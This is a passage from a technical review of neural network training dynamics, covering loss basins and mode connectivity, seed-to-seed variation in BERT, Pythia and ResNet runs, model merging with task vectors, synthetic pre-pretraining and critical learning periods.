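| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence turned active | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types together | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Results varied widely between copies in only one of HANS's six broad categories, the one in the table. All the copies failed on passive sentences, and nearly all did well on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

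McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss landscape has many minima that attract the model equally, so that small chance differences in training determine which one it reaches. They did not examine the landscape.

### Measuring the ridges between the copies

Juneja and colleagues did so a few years later, using the same 100 models. They measured loss on held-out MNLI examples, so their basins are regions of low test loss, not training loss. Repeating the analysis with training loss also gave a strong relation to HANS accuracy.

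The ordinary barrier can miss a ridge between two fine-tuned models, because mixing such models often lowers the loss. Suppose that the loss along the line between two models goes 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5. It never rises above the level of the ends, so the barrier is zero, yet there is a ridge in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

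CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of B( γθ₁ + (1−γ)θ₂ , βθ₁ + (1−β)θ₂ )

Here B is the loss barrier between two points, and γ and β, both between 0 and 1, mark the ends of the stretch. In the example, the stretch between the two dips has a barrier of 0.1, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

They computed this gap for every pair of models, then grouped the models with spectral clustering. This standard method treats a small gap as a strong link and forms groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It produced one group of 88 models and another of 12. Average accuracy on the word-overlap pairs was 30.1% in the large group and 9.6% in the small one.

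Another part of HANS suggests how the small group processed sentences. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept, but a model can get this wrong if it identifies "the artist slept" as a complete clause and treats every such clause as true. Models in the small group tended to make this mistake less often. Juneja and colleagues concluded that these models were insensitive to syntax and treated a sentence as little more than a collection of words. Models in the large group used sentence structure, though often through a crude shortcut of their own.

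Neuron order does not seem to explain the split. Juneja and colleagues tried to match the neurons of different copies, and the best match they found left every neuron in its original position.

A curved path of nearly constant loss still joined the two groups, as such paths do for image classifiers. Models along the path did poorly on the word-overlap pairs. The connected low-loss region therefore contains many models that rely on the shortcut, but fine-tuning usually reached models that did better.

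Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined where in the network the difference arises. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap pairs and built hybrids by joining the first layers of one copy to the remaining layers of another. Switching copies early in the network lowered accuracy on MNLI very little. Switching within the last quarter of the layers lowered it a lot if the two copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. Both groups had evidently learned much the same features in the early layers and diverged only near the output.

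### How well the group predicts behaviour

The two groups overlap more than you would expect from their averages. Within the large group, accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Based on the groups' sizes, averages and spreads, group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance among the 100 models, so most of the variation that McCoy and colleagues found was between models in the same group.

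Juneja and colleagues did better with a finer measure, which scored each model by how much closer it was to the centre of one group than to the other. When they measured closeness with convexity gaps, the score's correlation with HANS accuracy was more than 0.65 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 when they used ordinary barriers.

They also tested whether sharpness, the largest relative rise in loss that a tiny change to the weights can cause, could explain the pattern. If the models that relied on word overlap sat in narrower valleys, the loss would rise quickly on the way out, and this alone could produce the ridges. But sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly, and much less well than group membership did.

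The distance between the models' weights was a more serious alternative explanation, because it predicted HANS accuracy about as well as the convexity gap did. The barriers may therefore add little information beyond that distance. Juneja and colleagues reply that the basins could be keeping the models apart, and that the relation between distance and gap differs within and between groups. The groups also differed slightly on the original task, with average MNLI accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9%, so some of the difference on HANS may reflect overall model quality.

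The result most relevant to early commitment comes from 100 BERT models that Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned on another task, deciding whether two questions on Quora are duplicates. The models again formed two groups. To see whether those in the weaker group were merely slow to learn, the researchers compared the models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but models deep inside either group moved closer to its centre, so their membership became more fixed as training went on.

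This is some evidence that the models had settled on a group before fine-tuning ended. But fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, and nobody tried to push the models out of their groups. The two groups also behaved more alike here than on MNLI. On a diagnostic test with rearranged words, they scored 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed duplicates and false alarms.

The pattern was even weaker in other experiments. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, a single model out of 48 accounted for all the large gaps, and it generalized better than the rest. Juneja and colleagues also found no clear groups on MNLI when they replaced BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pre-training. Training the small classifier before the rest of the network removed most of the grouping in BERT. The two-basin split may therefore be specific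 to one model and one way of fine-tuning it. Whether it would appear in today's far larger models is unknown.

### Fifty pre-training runs

All the BERT copies shared their pre-training, which left them little room to diverge. Repeating the pre-training takes much more compute. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled fifty runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training text, and each run lasted 143,000 steps.

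Accuracy on standard tests rose at about the same time and to about the same level for nearly every seed of a given model size. The only exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy then fell sharply.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of trouble in simple statistics of the weights, such as their size and variance. They fitted a model that assigns each moment of a run to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one state too soon and later fell back to earlier ones. This departure began long before their accuracy dropped. But the signal was clear only in hindsight, and predicting a run's final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

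Runs with different seeds had similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. On a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

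Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the disagreement more closely, using five of the ten seeds at each size. If two models give the next token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the difference between their predictions is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Between about steps 16 and 256, the seeds became more alike, because all of them were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Seeds agreed best on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare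 words, they finished further apart than at the start of training.

The sharp divergence fell within the first 1.4% of training, about when some image classifiers commit to a basin. The timing may be a coincidence, since these runs started from different weights and Fehlauer and colleagues did not fork them or measure barriers. The later convergence suggests that early differences don't fix a model's predictions for good, since more training shrank at least some of those differences in the larger models.

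### Skills that only some seeds learn

Average scores can hide a split between runs that have a skill and runs that lack it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such splits by training the same model from many random seeds. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each model size, scores at many sizes were bimodal, forming a high cluster and a low cluster with few models in between.

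This could explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers usually train one model at each size. Even if the chance of success rises smoothly with size, a series of single runs can jump from failure to success at a size that depends on luck. Some minimum size is also necessary. Models with only one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it on a mix of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each proportion of exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the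 score expected from random guessing. With over 20%, every model scored around 25% or higher. A version of the model three times larger did not split at 10%.

The models that scored near zero did worse than guessing because they did not answer in the required format. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question and models that had not, and it is weak evidence about their knowledge.

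A third experiment is more like the BERT case, because both clusters had learned something. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. Given "The dog that can swim will bark," one rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, producing "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The other moves the first auxiliary, producing "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Other sentences in the training data could favour one of the rules. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models followed it on every test sentence, but some followed the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently.

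Accuracy can create an artificial split between runs, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as entirely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the loss on the correct answers, which changes smoothly, and still found clusters. In the Qwen runs, the loss on the training data as a whole was distributed across runs in a single smooth hump. Two runs can therefore have similar training loss even when only one has learned a particular skill.

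None of these experiments measured loss barriers between models, and the clusters cannot simply be basins in the linear sense. The 200 addition models started from different random weights, so they probably ended in about 200 different basins, yet they showed only two broad kinds of behaviour. Any link between the loss landscape and behaviour among these models would appear only after their weights were aligned, and nobody has looked for one. The Qwen models shared most of their starting weights, so some of them may have ended in the same basin.

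### Waiting for an attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the Pythia runs to see what happens when a skill appears. In one task, the model sees a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply that digit. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned this. All ten seeds of the two largest sizes did, but at different times. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

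The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant attention heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, their patterns were sparse, meaning that only a few tokens received much weight. One head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy.

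To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and left everything else alone. Changing 16 heads gave the earlier checkpoint most of the skill. Three other tasks gave similar results. This is better evidence than a correlation, though the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart. The rest of the network could already use the new attention patterns shortly before the jump, but perhaps not much earlier.

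Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which the right pattern is known. In one, the input is a row of 16 bits, and each output bit depends on whether an odd or even number of three particular input bits are 1. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped each time the model found the right inputs for another output bit. The order in which it found them varied between seeds. When they nudged the attention towards the right inputs, the flat stretches disappeared and training succeeded almost at once. Longer inputs made the search harder, and more attention heads made it easier, perhaps because each head searches separately.

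Under this account, a bimodal distribution could arise without any commitment. If a small model had a 0.5% chance of finding the pattern in every 1,000 steps, about half its runs would have the skill after 143,000 steps, and the rest could still acquire it with more training. If a larger model had a 2% chance, about 94% of its runs would succeed. Real chances are unlikely to stay constant, because the learning rate falls during training. Still, a run that ends without the skill has not necessarily committed to a solution that lacks it.

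Waiting is a less natural explanation for the models that turned statements into questions by the wrong rule, because they had found a rule that fitted their training questions. Forking such runs at different steps would show when the choice of rule becomes fixed, and measuring barriers between the copies would show whether the runs commit to a basin at the same time. The attention experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights and very simple tasks, so more complex skills may appear in other ways.

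### Differences inside one basin

If basins determined behaviour, networks in the same basin should behave alike. The fork experiments and *Flat oceans* already showed that they need not.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) tested how much networks in one basin can differ by building ensembles whose members all had to stay linearly connected. The accuracy of such an ensemble is a rough guide to how much its members differ. These single-basin ensembles did clearly worse than ensembles of independently trained networks, and the better connected the members were, the less they differed.

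The experimenters then used distillation, training the connected members to imitate networks from other basins. For convolutional networks, this almost closed the gap, so one basin can hold nearly as much useful variety as many basins. Ordinary training within one basin does not produce that variety, which is why separate runs still make better ensembles in practice.

Disagreement alone can be a misleading way to compare networks, because two networks that disagree may both be wrong. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) proposes counting how often networks make the same mistake, since an ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share.

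### Lucky seeds that are no better

Many differences between seeds are smaller than they look. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Researchers would normally treat a gap of that size on a well-studied benchmark as real progress.

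Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The best quarter of the runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images.

A simple model explains the spread. Suppose that each test image i has its own probability εᵢ of being misclassified by a random run, and that mistakes on different images are independent. With n images, the variance of the error rate across runs is then

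(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimated from the small excess that true accuracy (accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images) varies between runs by only about 0.03 points.

Independent mistakes are also evidence against distinct strategies. If half the runs relied on colour and half on shape, the same runs would tend to misclassify images with misleading colours. A small spread in overall accuracy could not rule this out, because the two strategies might be equally accurate. But Jordan also checked pairs of images, and the rate of joint mistakes differed by more than two points from what independence predicts in only five pairs. These runs started from different random weights, so they almost certainly ended in many different basins. On this task, the choice of basin seems to have had little effect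 beyond changing which individual images a run got wrong.

After 4 epochs of training instead of 64, true accuracy varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so some networks really were better than others. Most of this variation had disappeared by the end of full training.

Real differences reappeared when the test images were unlike the training images. For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Fine-tuning could also be unstable. On a paraphrase task, runs of the larger BERT varied by about 2 points, ten times as much as runs of the smaller one.

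The BERT results fit this pattern, since the runs agreed closely on familiar examples from MNLI and disagreed widely on unusual ones from HANS. Training data constrain a network's answers most on examples similar to those it has seen, so two solutions can differ more on other examples. Some properties vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how far one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

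## Does pre-training choose the basin for everything that follows?

Pre-training usually determines which basin a model stays in during a short round of fine-tuning, which is why engineers can merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. But longer pre-training made some language models easier to push into a different basin, and a barrier can form when the later training is on the scale of pre-training. A few hundred steps on artificial data before pre-training can also have lasting effects, though these vary a lot between runs.

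### Fine-tuned models that share a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues compared image classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained checkpoint with classifiers trained from random weights. The error stayed low along the straight line between two fine-tuned networks, but a barrier separated the networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning resembles a fork experiment in which the networks share pre-training and fork very late. But the task also changes at the fork, so the earlier fork results did not guarantee this outcome.

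Many language models that start from the same pre-trained model can also be linearly connected. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this shared starting point the most important reason. Transformers pre-trained separately are much harder to connect, and Li and Shen had to train an alignment between them first.

The survey's explanation is that fine-tuned models stay close together. Suppose that two networks are a distance d apart, and that the loss never curves downward by more than h along the line between them. The barrier then satisfies

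B ≤ h d² / 8

so halving the distance cuts the highest possible barrier to a quarter. This is only an upper limit, and distance can be a poor guide to the actual barrier. Among BERT models fine-tuned on the same task, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between the two.

### Merging by adding weight differences

Let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights and θ₁, …, θₙ the weights of n models fine-tuned from them. A common way to merge the models is

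θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ [ (θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θₙ − θ₀) ]

Each difference θᵢ − θ₀ is called a task vector, and λ scales the sum of these vectors. With λ = 1/n, the formula gives the plain average of the fine-tuned models.

Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), explains why this can work even when the models learned different tasks. If fine-tuning on task i took a single gradient step on all of that task's data, the task vector would be −η∇Lᵢ(θ₀). Adding the task vectors would then be exactly equivalent to one gradient step on the sum of the losses, as if one model had trained on every task at once. Over many steps the equivalence is only approximate, because each model computes its later gradients at different weights.

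A shared basin prevents the merged model from collapsing but does not make it good at every task. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on task A, and model B, which never trained on that task, has a loss of 1.0. If there is no barrier between them, averaging their weights guarantees only that the merged model's loss on task A is at most 0.6.

Merging can also improve a model's performance on new examples. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) mixes the weights of a robot-control model from before and after fine-tuning. The paper explains its gains using an idea from earlier work that training tends to stop near the edge of a low-error region, while averaging lands closer to the middle. Points near the middle often have slightly higher training loss but lower test error. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete.

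In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used the same formula during training. They trained a small GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text, one kind at a time, and kept a fraction λ of the change from each stretch before moving on to the next. With stretches of 512 minibatches, keeping 60% of each change improved the model's average prediction by 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.386 for keeping all of it. Lowering the learning rate by the same factor gave an improvement of 0.412, so the benefit did not come just from taking smaller steps.

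### When fine-tuning goes on for longer

Baumann and colleagues also looked for the point in training at which a model is no longer linearly connected to its starting weights. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics problems and mixed its original weights with checkpoints from throughout the run. Accuracy on a separate set of problems showed no pronounced dip, even for the latest checkpoints. But they found severe dips between the Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had undergone further training on the scale of pre-training. These models share their early training, so a common origin does not guarantee that two models stay linearly connected.

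Barriers can grow gradually during ordinary fine-tuning too. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few simple components. The barriers between models rose with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even for heavily overfitted models. The paper suggests that LoRA's restriction keeps the models in the pre-trained basin. A rise in loss of 0.35 is not negligible for a language model, but some of it may be an artefact of measuring barriers by subtracting the plain average of the two models' losses.

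### How hard is it to push a pre-trained model out?

Two fine-tuned models can share a basin simply because ordinary training noise is too weak to separate them. Kwok and colleagues repeated their single-disturbance experiment during fine-tuning to measure how much stronger a disturbance must be to separate the models.

| Pre-trained model | Starting checkpoints | Fine-tuning task | Effect of more pre-training |
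|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | from 0.24% to 100% of pre-training | CIFAR-10 after CIFAR-100, or the reverse | more stable |
| Image transformers | four finished models | CIFAR-100 | least stable when trained further before fine-tuning |
| MultiBERT | 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps | five language tasks | no consistent gain, and less stable on two tasks |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens | grade-school mathematics | less stable |

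The ResNet-50 results are the clearest evidence of a firm commitment. When fine-tuning started from the final pre-trained weights, a disturbance of 1% of the initial weights at the first step left a barrier of 0.01 or less. A ResNet-20 trained from random weights had shown large barriers after a disturbance a hundred times smaller. Checkpoints from about 30% of the way through pre-training were just as stable as the final one, but those from 0.24% behaved more like networks trained from scratch. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

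The disturbed copies still moved far apart. When a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, copies that differed by a disturbance of 0.001% ended up 39.4 units apart. A disturbance of 1%, a thousand times larger, left them only slightly farther apart, at 40.4 units. Fine-tuning magnified tiny differences, as training from scratch does, but the copies stayed in the same basin.

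Language models were less predictable. MultiBERT, a re-creation of BERT with public checkpoints from throughout its pre-training, was tested on five tasks: recognizing paraphrases, judging sentiment, judging grammar, deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and deciding whether one text implies another (RTE). On QNLI and RTE, the last checkpoint produced the highest barriers. OLMo-1B, a more modern language model, also became less stable with longer pre-training.

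The barriers in BERT seem to reflect real differences between the models. Pairs with higher barriers also differed more in how their last layers represented the same text, and weight matching found no neurons to reorder. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ordinary training noise was enough to separate fine-tuned BERT models into two groups.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the later MultiBERT checkpoints may have become brittle by overfitting their pre-training data, which the model had seen about 100 times. Their evidence is that, before fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was less accurate than the earlier two on QNLI and RTE. On QNLI it scored 44%, compared with 52% and 54%. But guessing would score about 50% on this task, and the models had not yet learned to answer in the required format, so these scores are weak evidence of what they had learned in pre-training. After fine-tuning,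 the last checkpoint was the most accurate, with 91% against 89% and 84%, so it was the best starting point for the task even if it was brittle.

The cause of the instability is therefore still unknown, and each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs. Still, the experiments show that more pre-training does not always fix the basin more firmly. Results from one of the image transformers also suggest this. It had extra training on ImageNet, and its barriers were about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without that training.

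### One small change to a frozen model

Fine-tuning may stay in one region because the pre-trained model can already do most of what the new task requires. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this idea on 18 language models. They froze all the weights and trained one list of numbers per layer, with the same list added to the model's internal state for every input. A model with 1.5 billion weights has about 40,000 of these numbers. On 17 tasks, training them raised average accuracy from 62% to about 75%, the same as LoRA, which trained over two hundred times as many numbers.

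They then trained shifts for the same behaviour from different seeds and tested five evenly spaced mixtures of each pair. The nine behaviours included answering in French, answering in bullet points and applying a letter cipher. The weakest mixture typically kept 99% of the improvement from the trained shifts.

For the five behaviours that follow a fixed rule, such as copying the input, the figure was 98%. It was zero on lines of the same length that ran from a trained shift towards a random direction. This control shows that not every change of that size preserves the behaviour. But the comparison is weak in another respect, because the random end of the line had never produced the behaviour, so performance was bound to fall along the line.

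The lines worked even when the two shifts were very different, which is a stronger result. In one model the shifts pointed about 83 degrees apart, so their midpoint keeps little more than half of either shift's length in that shift's own direction. Rotating or shrinking a single shift that much would normally remove more than half of the improvement. The lines probably still worked because the two shifts share a useful part and differ mostly in parts that do not matter, which averaging shrinks.

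Another experiment fits this explanation. Gröger and colleagues trained three shifts for the same behaviour on separate sets of eight examples. For traits such as answering in French, the average of the three shifts kept 59% of the improvement from full training, compared with 47% for a single shift.

These are straight lines between small additions to a frozen model, and the score measures how well the model follows the behaviour, not its loss. The results show that separate training runs arrive at compatible ways of drawing out an ability that pre-training has already built, but they do not show that fully fine-tuned models share a basin.

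Models acquire different abilities at different times during pre-training. Gröger and colleagues tried to make checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, a simple shift could produce only five or six of them. After 105 billion, less than 3% of the main pre-training stage, it could produce about 40. LoRA could already produce about 40 at 9 billion tokens, because it can add abilities that the model lacks. An early checkpoint therefore limits a change as simple as a shift far more than it limits further training of the weights.

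### Can a short first stage steer pre-training?

Pre-training normally starts from random weights, so a brief stage before it might affect the entire run. Researchers call this stage pre-pretraining and usually use artificial data with a simple structure for it. The experiments test for path dependence but can't show whether the early stage chooses the basin, because they compare the models' performance without measuring the barriers between them.

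One popular kind of data consists of brackets. In a Dyck language, every bracket closes and the pairs nest properly, as in ( [ { } ] ). In a shuffled version, the pairs can cross, as in ( [ ) ]. In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues reported, based on a single run, that a language model with a billion weights needed a third less English text to reach the same performance if it first trained on such data.

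Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with six European languages, four kinds of bracket data and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), using three seeds for each setup. Each model trained for 500 steps on brackets and then 10,000 steps on ordinary text. They measured how much sooner or later it reached the same loss as a model that was not trained on brackets.

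For the smallest models, there were 48 combinations of language, bracket data and tokenizer. All three seeds gained in 20 of these, all three lost in 6, and the other 22 were mixed. If brackets had no effect and each run were equally likely to gain or lose, we would expect all three seeds to gain in about 6 combinations and all three to lose in about 6. So brackets seem to help more often than chance, but a single run is a poor guide to whether they will help in a particular setup. The results were most reliable for English, with consistent gains in seven of eight combinations.

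### Gains that survive at larger scale

The models in that experiment saw fewer than three tokens of text per weight, far less than usual, so the effects might have faded with more training. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models for much longer. In their standard run, a model trained on shuffled brackets for 500 steps and then on 21 billion tokens of text. They used three model sizes and four mixtures of web pages, code and mathematics.

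| Model size | Gain from brackets first | Gain from 500 extra steps of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million weights | 0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 1 billion | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |

The figures are averages over ten tests of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. The comparison with ordinary text shows that the gains did not come just from extra training steps. In two longer runs, models with 3 billion weights that had started with brackets were still 1.2 and 1.6 points ahead after 100 billion tokens. In one of these runs, the model scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the ordinary model did after 84 billion. A model with 7 billion weights gained 0.6 points on average.

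Most of these results come from single runs, which is a concern given the variation that Riazhskykh and colleagues found. But scores rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of size and data, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Each step also used 32 times as many tokens as in the smaller experiment, which reduces training noise and may have made the effect easier to see.

### What the first stage teaches

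Earlier researchers had proposed that brackets prepare a model for grammar, because phrases nest inside one another as brackets do. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for this. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, only one of the 12 combinations showed a gain clearly larger than the fluctuations between checkpoints. The models improved in all 12 combinations, however, at repeating a list of words from earlier in the text, and in seven the improvement was clear.

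They suggest that brackets teach a model to find a particular earlier position, since each closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. Two other kinds of data support this account. In the first, a row of cells changes repeatedly according to a fixed rule, and the model has to find the matching cells in the previous state. This task involves no nesting, yet it raised scores by 1.2 points at the 3-billion-parameter size, nearly as much as brackets did. In the second, the model removes repeated symbols from a list, which requires tracking which symbols have appeared but not where.

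Starting with the second task lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points over the second half of training, and scores fell for all four data mixtures. This is the strongest sign of path dependence in these experiments, because thousands of steps of ordinary training had not repaired the damage from just 500 steps on an unsuitable task. The runs stopped at 21 billion tokens, so they don't show whether the damage is permanent.

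In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) started with formal logic instead, training a model to write the next step of a proof. They then replaced the parts that read and write symbols, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of text. Its final perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was only 1% lower than that of a model trained on text alone. But it averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the text-only model and 80.3% for one trained on brackets first.

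The gap on the simple tasks may be somewhat inflated, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models trained first on symbols reached 80%. This favours tasks where one of those models did unusually well. The Pythia runs also showed that the seed affects when small language models acquire skills, so measuring the advantage reliably would require repeated runs.

The middle layers of the model that began with logic also still represented text differently from those of the ordinary model after all the text training. Models that began with brackets or with tasks such as sorting ended up closer to the ordinary one, so the lasting difference depended on what the first stage taught, not only on whether there was a first stage.

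## Can later training undo an early commitment?

Early training can have effects that a long stretch of good training does not undo. Networks that first saw blurred images, or only a small part of their data, finished less accurate than networks that started fresh. Raising the learning rate again recovers most or all of the lost accuracy. But a network can regain its accuracy and still show effects of its early training. It can also move to another basin and get worse.

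### Blurred images first

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modeled their experiment on a finding from biology. Kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose sharp vision in that eye, and biologists call the sensitive window a critical period. To imitate a cataract, the researchers shrank the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained convolutional networks on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on the sharp ones for 160 more, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp images.

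If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. The researchers also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in an otherwise normal run. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and later blur had little or no effect.

Networks soon recovered from two other early handicaps, upside-down images and shuffled class labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but when trained on blurred ones, it learns that images have no fine detail.

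The optimizer's running averages fade too quickly to account for the damage. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* gives the half-life of a running average with decay rate β as log(0.5)/log(β) steps. Adam's slower average usually has a β of 0.999, so its half-life is about 690 steps, or less than two epochs here. Damage that remains after 160 epochs of training on sharp images must therefore be in the weights.

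### Which layers do the work

To look for the cause, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights. If p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, the total Fisher information is

tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The average runs over the training images, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A large value means that small changes to the weights alter the predictions a lot. Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss.

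In normal training, the network's Fisher information rose steeply over the first epochs and fell once accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. A network trained only on sharp images had most of its Fisher information in the middle layers, while 100 epochs of blurred images shifted it to the top layers. The middle layers partly recovered their share if sharp images returned early enough, but the distribution across layers hardly changed if they returned late.

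The researchers suggest that a run passes through a narrow, highly curved bottleneck and then enters a wide valley, where it stays trapped even if the data change. This is consistent with early commitment to a basin, though they did not measure loss barriers. They also point out a problem with the idea that a single bad region attracts networks trained on blurred images. Each network would either escape or get stuck, so accuracy should drop suddenly once the blurred training lasts long enough, but it fell smoothly. A range of basins of varying quality could still produce a smooth curve.

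### A race between two pathways

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in networks that have no ReLU or other nonlinear step and are simple enough to analyse with calculus. Two pathways, like two eyes, process the same input, and the network adds their outputs.

Consider one feature of the task, with strength 1. Suppose that each pathway has D layers, and that every layer multiplies the feature by u in the first pathway and by v in the second. The network has learned the feature when u^D + v^D = 1. Under gradient flow,

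du/dt = u^(D−1) (1 − u^D − v^D) and dv/dt = v^(D−1) (1 − u^D − v^D)

While both pathways train, u and v grow in proportion in the two-layer network, so their ratio stays constant. In the three-layer network, 1/v − 1/u stays constant instead. If u and v both start at 0.01 and the second pathway is blocked until u reaches 0.02, that pathway ends up supplying 20% of the feature in the two-layer network but less than 0.001% in the three-layer network.

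Whichever of u and v gets a brief head start therefore ends up contributing nearly all of u^D + v^D, and extra layers make the imbalance more extreme. Kleinman and colleagues saw this effect of depth in simulations with 2 to 13 layers. A late block has no effect because u^D + v^D has already reached 1 and nothing remains to learn.

The winner of the race does not affect the network's output. A second task, filling in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table, tested accuracy on unseen data. The networks trained first on a table of rank 10 and then on one of rank 5, where rank is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the table. A long first stage made a three-layer network worse at filling in the second table when 2,000 entries were known, but did no lasting harm when 3,000 or 4,000 were known.

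The number of free parameters may explain this. A rank-10 table of this size has 1,900 of them, so a network that has already learned ten patterns can come close to fitting any 2,000 entries without finding the right five patterns. Ten patterns cannot fit 3,000 arbitrary entries, so the network has to change its solution to fit the new data. If this explanation is right, early training has a lasting effect only where several solutions fit the later data.

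### Starting with part of the data

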